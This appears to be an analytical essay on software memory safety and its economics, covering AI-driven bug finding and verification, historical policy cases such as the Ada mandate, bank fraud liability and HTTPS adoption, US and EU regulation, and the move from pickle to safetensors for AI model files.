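The proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A proof fails where the program has a flaw, so the work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

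Comparing line counts exaggerates the progress, because the seL4 developers proved that their kernel does what its specification requires, while Claude mostly proved that programs don't crash. A program can run without crashing and still be insecure. For example, Claude found a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that let an attacker forge a certificate for any website, and a proof that the library never crashes would not have ruled out this flaw.

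The proofs also don't cover multithreaded programs, libraries loaded while a program runs, faulty hardware, or code that no fuzz test reaches. Claude worked on code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few servers or personal computers use. A week later, the security company Zellic announced a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the usual design for those machines. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first of its kind.

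Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating what the program should do. This is less of a problem for memory safety because the requirement is nearly the same for every program, so engineers don't have to work out a separate specification for each library.

A team that verifies its C code doesn't need to adopt a new language or write code to connect it with C. But a proof about one version may not hold for the next, so the team has to repair it after each change. The Rust compiler repeats its checks at every build, with almost no extra effort. Proof therefore looks most useful for mature libraries that change slowly, and Rust for code still in development.

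### Finding flaws faster than maintainers fix them

In April 2026, Anthropic and twelve large technology partners started Project Glasswing to use Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before attackers did. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Anthropic publishes separate figures for open-source software. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

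| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Human review is the slowest step before a report goes out. Once the report is sent, a maintainer has to understand the flaw, write a fix and release it, and users have to install it.

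The totals overstate the problem somewhat. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that three November totals were lower than October's because many reports were duplicates. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared how Claude and the maintainers rated the severity of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Of five findings in curl, a tool for transferring data, only one proved to be a vulnerability.

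Maintainers can fix a larger share of flaws when they receive fewer reports. FuzzingBrain, a smaller AI system, found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and the maintainers have patched 36 of them, or 58%. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, an open-source developer, who described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. Stanley added that maintainers were using similar tools to write fixes. At the final of a DARPA competition in August 2025, automatic systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, so writing patches may not be the bottleneck for long. Maintainers still have to check that each patch works and breaks nothing else.

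Of the 95 CVE records on Anthropic's November list, 65 (68%) are labeled as out-of-bounds access or use-after-free, which are both memory-safety errors. Two of the overflows, in the telephone software Asterisk and the smart-card library OpenSC, come from copying data of unlimited length into a fixed-size buffer, as `greet` does. The 68% share partly depends on which projects Anthropic searched, since many of them are written in C. The list also includes an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, which Amazon wrote in Rust.

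### Anderson's arithmetic

Easier searching for bugs helps both attackers and defenders. In 2001, Anderson used a simple model to show why attackers had the advantage. In the model, a large product has a million bugs, and finding any given one takes a billion hours of testing on average. Any tester, including an attacker, therefore finds about one new bug per 1,000 hours at first.

The defender spends 10 million hours testing, 10,000 times as long as the attacker, and finds about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total. There is a 99% chance that the attacker's bug is not among them. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would require 100 million hours of testing.)

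Now suppose AI multiplies the testing on both sides. The chance that a tester finds a particular bug in *t* hours is

1 − e^(−*t*/1,000,000,000).

The last two columns show how many of the attacker's bugs still work, first if the defender fixes everything it finds, and then if it has the staff to fix only 10,000.

| Testing by both sides | Attacker finds | Defender finds | Still usable if all are fixed | Still usable if 10,000 are fixed |
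|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2001 | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 10 | 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 63% | 37 | 99 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 990 |

If defenders can fix every bug they find, cheaper testing at first weakens security and then greatly improves it, because they eventually find almost every bug. If the number of fixes stays the same, more testing helps only attackers. Anthropic's figures are closer to the second case so far, since maintainers have patched an eighth of the flaws reported to them.

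If developers remove a whole class of bugs at once, they don't have to find each one first, and it doesn't matter how well the attacker searches for them. Suppose 70% of the million bugs are memory errors and a safer language or compiler could prevent all of them. An attacker who did 1,000 times the testing would then find 300 bugs instead of 1,000. Developers who fixed the same 700,000 bugs one at a time, at 10,000 a year, would need 70 years. Anderson suggested in 2001 that a new compiler might remove every stack overflow at once.

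*The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (Cable, 2026) makes the same case with today's models. Cable, who worked on secure design for the US government and now runs a company that secures AI-written code, says nearly all the flaws these models find belong to known classes. A defence against one class will therefore keep working against stronger models, but it will not be enough by itself, because in the example 300,000 other bugs remain.

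Anderson assumed that different testers find different bugs, but people who use similar AI models may well find the same ones. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Such overlap helps defenders who fix bugs quickly. VulnCheck warns that it is dangerous for those with long backlogs, because attackers may find and exploit the same flaws before the defenders review them.

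Using AI to search for flaws also weakens the advice to leave old code alone, because Claude has found flaws that went unnoticed for years. The November list includes a use-after-free bug in OpenSSL that was rated critical.

Rewriting every old program at once would still be risky, because replacements can bring new flaws, as Ubuntu's Rust tools did, and AI tools can search Rust code for them too. *rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026) describes running such a search on popular Rust libraries and the Rust parts of Chromium. For an old library that handles untrusted data, a port now looks worth considering if the library has good tests. If the tests are poor, proofs or a hardened C++ library would be less risky.

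### Code that AI writes

AI could also speed up the move to safer languages by writing new code in them. An agent doesn't need months to learn Rust's ownership rules, so programmers' unfamiliarity with the language matters less. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, Matsakis (2026) quotes David Tolnay of Meta, who reported that the company's engineers had written twice as much Rust so far in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. TypeScript, which is also memory-safe, grew even faster at Meta. Both languages grew as agents spread, but Tolnay's figures don't show whether the agents or the engineers chose them.

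Matsakis, one of Rust's designers, argues that a strict compiler suits agents because it rejects many of their mistakes immediately. Bun's 16,000 compiler errors were useful for the same reason. A compiler can catch mistakes that tests miss, but it cannot check whether the program does what its users want.

Models have tended to write Python when the prompt doesn't specify a language. Lukas Twist and colleagues tested eight models in 2025 and found that the models used Python for at least 90% of small problems that any language could solve. The models also used Python more than any other language when starting projects for which it was a poor choice. Newer models may differ. Defaulting to Python doesn't harm memory safety, but it doesn't reduce the amount of C in kernels either.

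Memory-safe code can still be insecure. BaxBench, a test by researchers at ETH Zurich and Berkeley, runs attacks on server code that AI models write for web applications. In the first tests, in early 2025, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that otherwise worked. Cable puts the rate for the best models at roughly 20–40%, depending on the model and whether the instructions mention security. All six languages in BaxBench are memory-safe, so switching languages would prevent almost none of these flaws.

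People don't necessarily write more secure code than AI. About 42% of the freelancers in the password study by Naiakshina and colleagues delivered insecure code at first, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. But AI produces far more code, so the number of flaws can rise even if a smaller share of programs is insecure. If a team ships five times as many programs and the insecure share falls from 40% to 20%, it ships two and a half times as many insecure programs.

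Cable's customers increasingly report flaws that depend on context. For example, an agent may write a file-access check that looks correct without knowing that the company forbids contractors to see the file. Only someone who knows that rule can put it into the instructions or the tests. Choosing a programming language is simpler, since a manager can settle it with one line of instructions. Without that line, an agent adding a feature to a C++ program will usually write more C++.

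## Which outside pressures have changed behaviour

A manager who can choose a programming language with one line of instructions still needs a reason to do so. Governments, courts, customers and browser makers have all tried to give software companies reasons to improve security, and the results help distinguish between explanations of slow adoption. If vendors neglect security because others bear the harm, they should change once they have to pay for it. If switching costs hold them back, orders to switch should lead to delays and exemptions until somebody makes switching cheaper. If programmers mostly follow habit, a new default should work better than making vendors pay or ordering them to switch.

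### The Ada mandate

The US Defense Department used the most direct method: it told its programmers which language to use, though to cut costs rather than to improve security. By a widely cited estimate in the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), the department's systems used at least 450 languages and dialects in the 1970s, and often only the original contractor could maintain a program. The department had Ada designed as a common replacement and required it for new mission-critical systems in 1983 and for most of its other software in 1987.

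Congress later passed a law requiring Ada wherever it was cost-effective. Its auditors at the GAO reported in *Programming Language* (1991) that all the services required Ada for weapons, but only the Army and the Air Force did for information systems. The services also interpreted the rules on exemptions differently.

A project that wanted to use a language other than Ada needed a waiver from an official near the top of its service. It had to pick a language from an approved list and show that this would cost less over the system's life. The services granted only 31 waivers between 1992 and the Council's review, yet in 1994 Ada made up only 33% of the mission-critical code in conventional high-level languages. Another 22% was in C, which had never been on the approved list. Some of that code was older than the mandate, so the shares don't measure compliance exactly.

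The National Research Council concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the rule requiring a waiver to use a language other than Ada. Most waiver requests succeeded, but managers feared that asking would reflect badly on them. Some used another language without a waiver, and others used Ada where it was a poor choice. If every project had obeyed the rule, the officials in charge would not have had the expertise to judge all the requests.

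Few companies outside defence adopted Ada. The language appeared in 1980, but good compilers took several more years, and the early ones were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. Companies that tried Ada in the mid-1980s and rejected it had invested in other languages by the time the tools improved. Suppliers of commercial components usually offered an interface for C first and one for Ada months or years later. Only six of the 53 leading American computer-science programmes taught Ada. The US Department of Defense had also lost influence as a customer, because the commercial software market had grown much faster than its purchases.

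The National Research Council advised the US Department of Defense to keep requiring Ada for weapons and other warfighting software and to drop the requirement elsewhere. It also said the department should either spend about $15 million a year on Ada tools and training or end the requirement entirely. The department was then planning to cut its support for Ada to almost nothing, and in 1997 it dropped the requirement. The Council believed that Ada had given the department better weapons software at a lower lifetime cost, but admitted that the data alone were too weak to prove it. Two of the companies represented on its committee sold Ada products.

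Some Ada suppliers welcomed the end of the mandate. In *Ada business rebounds in post-mandate software world* (Keller, 2000), John Carbone of Green Hills Software said the company's Ada business was growing by 40–50% a year and wondered whether the mandate had put off civilian customers. He also admitted that overall demand was not growing quickly and that Green Hills was picking up work its competitors had dropped.

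The department had more than 50 million lines of Ada in its weapons systems by the time it ended the mandate, so the policy had an effect. But it failed to create a market that could support the language without government money. A mandate for memory safety today might do better, since Rust and several other memory-safe languages already have free, mature compilers.

### Who pays for cash-machine fraud

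Cash machines allow a cleaner comparison, because banks in different countries ran similar systems under different rules. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. According to Anderson (2001), banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

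A British case shows how hard it could be for a customer to dispute a withdrawal. In 1992, a police constable named John Munden complained about withdrawals he said he had not made. His building society insisted that its system was secure, and in 1994 a court convicted him of attempted fraud. He won his appeal in 1996, after the building society refused to let the defence's expert examine its computers.

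Anderson attributes the lower American spending to the banks using the money more effectively. A bank that has to refund disputed withdrawals has a reason to find out how each one happened and to buy whatever settles the dispute, such as a camera at the machine, while a bank that can reject the complaint learns nothing from it.

Four countries make a small sample, and they differ in more than their rules of evidence. But customers who expect to lose a dispute may not bother to complain, so the European banks probably had more fraud than they recorded, which would make the true difference larger. Critics of rules that make the bank pay worry that customers will become careless or lie. If American customers did so, the effect was too small to cancel out the benefit.

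In terms of the invented release decision, the American rule raised the bank's share of the harm to nearly 100% and left the choice of technology to the bank. Software vendors could respond in the same way, but responsibility is harder to assign because customers install and configure a vendor's product, whereas a bank runs its own machines. Equifax, for example, could have avoided its breach by installing a patch.

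### Microsoft after the worms

Microsoft changed its practices in 2002 without a new law requiring it to. In July 2001, the Code Red worm used a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web-server software to infect more than 350,000 computers in a day, and a second worm, Nimda, followed in September. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, then recommended that organisations hit by both worms look for another web server. Apache was an obvious alternative, as it was free and already more popular.

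On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates told all employees by email to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. Over the next few months, about 8,500 people working on Windows stopped writing new features, took security training, and reviewed their code and default settings. Microsoft put the cost at about $100 million. The next server version, Windows Server 2003, shipped late, with the web server switched off by default. Microsoft then made the practices permanent as its Security Development Lifecycle, which became compulsory in 2004.

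Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, two of the Microsoft engineers behind the programme, published early results in 2005. Microsoft issued 62 security bulletins rated critical or important for Windows 2000 in its first year on the market, and 24 for Windows Server 2003 in its first year, a fall of 61%. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because Microsoft began releasing fixes monthly in October 2003 and often combined several flaws in one bulletin. Flaws in features that are off by default also tend to get lower ratings.

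The review missed some serious flaws too. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a buffer overflow that was also present in Windows Server 2003. Microsoft kept its C and C++ code, and memory errors still made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year in the late 2010s. The worms and the threat of losing customers led the company to write C++ more carefully, at a time when it had no practical alternative for an operating system.

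Microsoft had dominated desktop computing for years before the worms, so market dominance alone does not explain the timing. Its customers had more influence than most customers because they could see the damage themselves and, at least for web servers, could switch to another product.

### Encrypting the web

Most websites did not encrypt their traffic in 2015, although the technology was 20 years old. Without encryption, anyone on the same network can read or alter a page on its way to the visitor. The website's owner has little to lose from this, so slow adoption fits the market explanation. Switching to encryption also took money and work. The owner needed a certificate, a file that proves to browsers that a server belongs to the site. Certificates usually cost money, and somebody had to install and renew them by hand.

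Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation backed by Mozilla and others, removed most of that cost. In December 2015 it began offering everyone free certificates. A program on the server requests a certificate, proves it controls the site by publishing a file there, installs the certificate, and renews it before its 90-day term ends. In 2020 Let's Encrypt served 192 million websites on a budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site.

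Browser makers put pressure on websites to encrypt their pages. From January 2017, Google's Chrome displayed "Not secure" next to the address of any unencrypted page that asked for a password or credit card number. In July 2018, it extended the warning to all unencrypted pages. Let's Encrypt published the following shares of page loads that were encrypted, based on data from Firefox users.

| Date | Encrypted page loads | What had changed by then |
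|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | About 40% | Free certificates had just become available |
| June 2017 | 58% | Chrome warned about pages that asked for passwords or card numbers |
| February 2020 | 81% | Chrome warned about every unencrypted page |

The share rose by about one percentage point a month in the first period and 0.7 points a month in the second, so the stronger warning did not visibly speed up adoption. The warning may still have helped, because the owners who had not switched by 2018 were probably the least willing to switch.

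Several other things happened at the same time. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 made people more aware of surveillance. Google began to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in 2014, and browsers supported a faster version of the web's basic protocol only on encrypted connections. The White House ordered federal agencies to encrypt their public websites by the end of 2016. Large hosting companies turned encryption on for all their customers, so many site owners got it without making a decision. It is unclear from the figures how much each of these contributed, but nearly all either made encryption easier or gave site owners a direct reason to want it.

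### American guidance since 2022

For memory safety itself, the US government has relied mainly on advice. The National Security Agency (NSA) recommended memory-safe languages in November 2022. A year later, the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from four other countries asked software makers in *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (CISA, 2023) to publish plans for eliminating memory-safety flaws.

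In October 2024, the first version of CISA's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024), available from the FBI, asked software makers to publish a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026. The revised version of January 2025 sets the deadline at the end of 2025. It classes starting a new product line in C or C++ for critical infrastructure as dangerous if a memory-safe language is readily available. The guidance advises makers to begin with the code most exposed to attack, such as code that handles network traffic or encryption. Products whose support ends before 2030 need no roadmap. The guidance is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

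CISA does not appear to have published how many companies met the deadline, so the request cannot count as a success. Hundreds of companies signed CISA's broader Secure by Design pledge (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*), but they promised only to work towards its goals and report on their progress.

Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) says that years of such pledges have "underdelivered". CISA's review, published in August 2026, found that 41.5% of the flaws in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belonged to types that had been among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. This is discouraging, but it doesn't show whether the roadmaps worked, because the review covers the government's fiscal years 2024 and 2025, which ended three months before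 the roadmap deadline, and many of the flaws were in code written long before anyone asked for a roadmap.

Some of the industry resisted even voluntary measures. In September 2023, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, warned that converting trillions of lines of code would introduce new flaws and take money away from measures such as stronger logins. DFRLab's *The Great Despiser* replied that nobody had proposed converting everything, and that the association offered no data even though its members were well placed to supply it. Later evidence partly supports both sides. Ubuntu's Rust tools did introduce new flaws, as the association predicted, but Android's experience suggests that having fewer changes to withdraw makes up for the extra effort of writing new code in safer languages.

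The Biden administration also used the government's position as a customer. From 2022, agencies that wanted to use certain software products first had to obtain a signed statement from the producer that it followed secure development practices. The requirement had more force than the guidance because lying to a federal customer can bring legal penalties, but it did not require any particular programming language.

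The Trump administration withdrew this requirement on 23 January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called it "unproven and burdensome" and told each agency to set requirements that match its own risks. Agencies may still ask for the statement, and Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the earlier material as now discretionary. A producer may therefore face strict requirements from one department and looser ones from another, which weakens its reason to change a product it sells to both.

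The administration has continued to encourage companies to adopt memory-safe languages. CISA's *New Guidance Released Reducing Memory Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) announced another guide on the subject, written with the NSA in June 2025. But the two CISA officials who led Secure by Design, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, took the government's resignation offer in April 2025, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. In November 2026 they started their own organisation to continue the work.

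### European law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets binding rules for most hardware and software products sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. The maker must assess the product's security risks, ship it with safe default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Authorities can order a product off the market and fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

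A second law, the revised Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, explicitly including software, without proving that the maker was careless. The two laws take effect in stages, under the timetable adopted in 2024.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must give an early warning of an actively exploited flaw within 24 hours of learning of it |
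| 9 December 2026 | The new liability rules cover products that reach the market after this date |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act applies, including the security requirements for new products |

Neither law requires a memory-safe language. A maker that keeps its C++ code can probably comply with the Cyber Resilience Act by assessing the risk, using mitigations and fixing flaws quickly. But it must now tell the authorities within a day about each memory error that attackers exploit, and from the end of 2027 it will have to fund fixes for years after the sale. A company that expects many such errors therefore has more reason to prevent them. Makers assess most products themselves, but the Act requires outside checks for some higher-risk products, such as certain firewalls.

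The liability rules are strict but narrow. A maker cannot use its licence to exclude liability to an injured person, although American vendors commonly include such exclusions. If the evidence is too technical for the victim to prove a defect, a court may presume one. The maker can also be liable for failing to supply a security update. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or the loss of data that they don't use for work.

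The Directive would not cover many of the losses described so far. Delta could not claim its $500 million, because it is a company and its loss was financial. People whose records were stolen from Equifax could not claim for the hours they spent checking accounts, but someone whose family photographs were destroyed by a flaw in a home storage device could claim for that loss. The Directive therefore raises the vendor's share of the harm most for consumer devices and for products that can injure people, such as cars and medical equipment.

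A maker can escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence looks weak for a buffer overflow that a standard fuzzer would find, and it will become weaker as AI tools find flaws that people have missed for decades.

### For and against liability

Governments are moving in different directions on liability for cyber breaches. The British government, which had relied on voluntary codes, announced in its October 2026 budget that it would consult on where liability should sit. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) links the decision to attacks such as the one on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, which cost the economy an estimated £1.9 billion. In the United States, the 2023 national strategy called for shifting liability to software makers, but the March 2026 strategy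 reversed that position, according to BISI's *Trump's Cyber Strategy*. The new strategy promises to "address liability", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, but in a passage about reducing the burden on business. Some senators have proposed limiting technology companies' liability, which the privacy group EPIC opposes in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*.

The economic case for liability follows from the release example. A vendor that has to pay for enough of the harm will remove flaws without a regulator telling it how. The history of cash machines suggests that real companies respond this way.

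The rule could hurt small vendors, however. If every vendor had to spend at least $50,000 a year on insurance and legal advice, that minimum would be 5% of revenue for a company with sales of $1 million but only 0.005% for one with sales of $1 billion. This could protect the largest vendors from competition. The rule would also deter small vendors less than it appears to, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

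Liability would be harder on volunteers who give their code away. OpenSSL was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found Heartbleed. If half a million websites had sued its developers, the sensible response would have been to stop publishing the library. The EU laws avoid this by exempting free software that people develop or supply outside a business. A company that builds such a library into a commercial product becomes responsible for the whole product. This puts the duty on a company that earns money from the code and gives it a reason to help pay for the library's upkeep. Foundations and companies that support open-source projects have lighter duties under the Cyber Resilience Act and face no fines.

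The hardest problem is deciding what a careful vendor would have done. No large program is free of flaws, so making vendors pay for every one would punish careful and careless companies alike. Most proposals outside Europe would therefore make a vendor liable only for negligence. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented, or

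*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the amount by which it lowers the probability of the harm, and *L* is the size of the loss.

For example, the company described earlier spends $347,000 on security, although $900,000 would be best for society. It would be negligent because the extra $553,000 would reduce everyone's expected losses by about $1.24 million. But the example assumes an exact formula for the probability of a breach, while a real court would have to rely on experts who disagree about that probability.

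A vendor could also defend itself by pointing out that its competitors write C++ too. Hand rejected that kind of defence in 1932. Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios, which few tugs carried at the time. Hand ruled against the owners anyway, because an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A court could reason in the same way about bounds checks, which slowed Google's software by 0.30% and required few changes to its code. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a full rewrite in Rust.

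Liability could also make companies less open. A company that fears lawsuits may avoid looking for flaws or recording them, since a record of a known but unfixed flaw would help the plaintiff. One common answer is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a vendor from claims if it followed a defined set of practices. Vendors would know what standard they had to meet, and small firms could plan for the cost. But vendors might do only what is on the list, even after attackers or tools had changed. The Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024) traces questions like these through decades of discussion.

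### A standard that buyers could demand

Safe harbours and purchasing contracts both need a definition of good practice. In *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety*, Watson and 20 co-authors from universities and industry argued in 2025 that memory safety has no such definition. A government buying memory-safe routers would not know what to require. Demanding Rust would exclude a supplier who had achieved the same protection with CHERI hardware or a mathematical proof, while asking only for "memory safety" would let a supplier offer ordinary C with a few mitigations.

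The column's proposed standard would describe the protection required without prescribing a technology. It would have several levels, with a lower one for mitigations that stop an attack only with some probability, such as memory tagging, and a higher one for methods that always stop a given kind of error. The standard would also explain how much unsafe code a Rust program may contain and how to judge a product that combines several methods. In one of the column's examples, a regulator could use these levels to require strong memory safety in every wireless access point sold after 2034.

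Watson and colleagues attribute slow adoption partly to the lemons problem, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, and for which a reliable label is a common remedy. They add that vendors can truthfully say their products match current best practice. A standard that defined better practice would weaken that defence.

A standard does not create demand, though. The Defense Department had a precise standard for Ada and the power to require the language, but its own projects still avoided it. Labels can also lose their meaning if vendors choose who awards them, as Anderson found with the Common Criteria. Some of the co-authors developed CHERI, so they would benefit from a standard that treats it as equal to Rust, although buyers would also benefit from competition between the two.

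Even with a standard, Watson and colleagues expect the change to take decades. In their timeline, almost all makers of new security-critical systems adopt strong memory safety by 2037, and almost all makers of other new systems do so over the following decade. Old products would stay in use for longer in protected environments. The timeline was drawn up before AI agents ported half a million lines of code in 11 days, so it may overestimate the cost of replacing old software.

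### What the successful cases share

The cases differ in how much it cost someone to ignore the pressure and how easily they could comply.

| Case | Who lost by ignoring the pressure | How easy it was to comply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada mandate | Few people, since projects could skip the waiver | Hard at first, with poor and expensive compilers | Much Ada in weapons, little elsewhere |
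| American cash-machine rules | The bank | Each bank could choose its own method | Less fraud at lower cost |
| Worms and Microsoft's customers | Microsoft | Expensive, but possible with its own staff | New practices within months, same languages |
| Web encryption | The website's owner, whose visitors saw a warning | Free and mostly automatic | From about 40% to 81% of page loads in four years |
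| US memory-safety roadmaps | Nobody | A plan is cheap, but carrying it out is not | Unknown |

In each success, the party that could fix the problem lost money, customers or visitors if it did nothing, and it had a practical way to comply. The failure of the Ada mandate shows that an order is not enough when people can evade it and the tools are poor. The two successes with the clearest results also had a reliable way to detect failure. Chrome checked every page automatically, and the bank learned of every disputed withdrawal. The Defense Department had no reliable way to find out which projects had ignored its Ada rule.

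Whether the pressure prescribes a method seems to matter less. The rules on cash machines left the method to the banks, while the browser makers insisted on one kind of encryption, and both worked. There are too few cases to tell how much each feature contributes. All of them are also well known, and some unsuccessful attempts with the same features may have been forgotten.

These results support parts of three explanations. Banks and Microsoft acted when they bore more of the harm, which fits the market view. Many website owners switched to encryption once it cost almost nothing, which fits the switching-cost view. Defaults also matter, because hosting companies that turned encryption on for everyone reached owners who would never have thought about it. The view that low investment was reasonable is weakest for cash machines, where the banks that neglected security ended up spending more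 and losing more.

Software makers now have free memory-safe languages and cheaper ways to port old code, and an auditor can check which language a product uses. But most of them suffer no direct loss if they do nothing. European law will impose one for some products. The owners of operating systems and app stores could also impose one without waiting for a government, much as Chrome did to promote encryption. For example, Watson and colleagues suggest letting companies block memory-unsafe apps on the phones they manage.

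## Whether the same incentives act on AI companies

AI companies started with far less old code than the makers of operating systems, and researchers had been explaining the economics of insecure software for two decades before chatbots became popular. If old code were the main cause of slow adoption, the AI industry should have adopted security practices faster than it did.

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for CISA, Lai and Spring complained that AI developers kept taking on technical debt, meaning shortcuts that take more work to fix later. They called AI the "high interest credit card" of such debt. One of their examples was model files, which can run an attacker's code on the computer that opens them.

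### Model files that can run code

A trained AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers share a model by saving its weights in a file that others download, usually from Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. For years the usual file format was pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Simplified, the instructions for a table of weights might be:

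1. Find the function that builds a table.
2. Take the following numbers as its input.
3. Call the function.

Python carries out these instructions as it loads the file. The first one is dangerous because it lets a file name almost any Python function, including one that runs operating-system commands. An attacker can publish a model that steals passwords as soon as somebody loads it. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

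In September 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, a format without such instructions. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header itself and then the raw numbers. The header for a table of two rows and two columns could look like this:

```json
{"weights": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 2], "data_offsets": [0, 16]}}
```

A safetensors file records each table's number type, shape and position in the file. It has no place for the name of a function, so loading the file can't call one. The format therefore rules out the attack by design, whereas pickle users have to avoid malicious files, much as C programmers have to avoid overflows. The software that reads safetensors files is written in Rust, according to PyTorch, the project behind the most popular library for building models.

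The format stores only numbers, so anyone who shares a model with an unusual structure has to supply the program for it separately, and that program could also be malicious.

### How much pickle remains

Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. About 44.9% contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model only in that format. Repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, and the number was rising.

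*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same download threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023 (9.3%). The two percentages do not measure a trend, because the first covers both old and new models, but they suggest the pattern seen in Android, where developers adopted the safer option for new work and left most of the old work in place. The new repositories with pickle files include models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular has 7.2 million downloads a month.

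Less than four years after safetensors appeared, nine in ten new popular repositories did not use pickle. After a similar period, Rust made up less than 1% of the Linux kernel. Safetensors probably spread faster mainly because a model's weights are the same numbers in either format, so nobody has to rewrite a program to switch. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format on the company's site and reports work with the PyTorch team to build it into PyTorch's core.

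Old model files are easy to convert, so they are a good test of the explanations that don't depend on switching costs. Hugging Face offers a free tool that converts a PyTorch model and proposes the new file to the repository's owner. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) covers these proposals up to August 2024. Owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% open. In a separate sample of older repositories, 98.7% of those that adopted safetensors also kept the old file, so users could still load the dangerous version.

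Some owners had good reasons to hesitate, because developers reported that some converted files would not load or made the model perform worse, and checking for such problems takes time. Anyone can request a conversion of anyone else's public model, so many owners received proposals they hadn't asked for and may never have read. The share of proposals that owners accepted rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

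One developer who recommended safetensors said its faster loading mattered more than the precaution. Java also spread through advantages that programmers could see. The market explanation fits too, because if an attacker tampers with an old pickle file, the people who download it suffer and its owner loses little. Hugging Face, whose business depends on people trusting what they download, paid for safetensors, as Google and Microsoft later paid for Rust tools they needed themselves. The lemons theory fits poorly, because anyone can see a file's format before downloading it.

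Hugging Face wrote that pickle had been "an acceptable risk when ML was still budding". This is close to the ship-first attitude that Anderson described in 2001. The judgment may have been correct, because an attacker had little to gain when a few researchers exchanged models with colleagues they knew.

Safe defaults have helped less than they could have. PyTorch has a restricted loader, on by default since version 2.6, that lets a pickle file call only functions from a short approved list. But Kellas and colleagues found that 219 of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories (15.4%) contained a model that the loader blocks. Some library maintainers responded by switching the loader off. Anyone who loads a model through flair, a library for analysing text, loses the protection without changing a setting.

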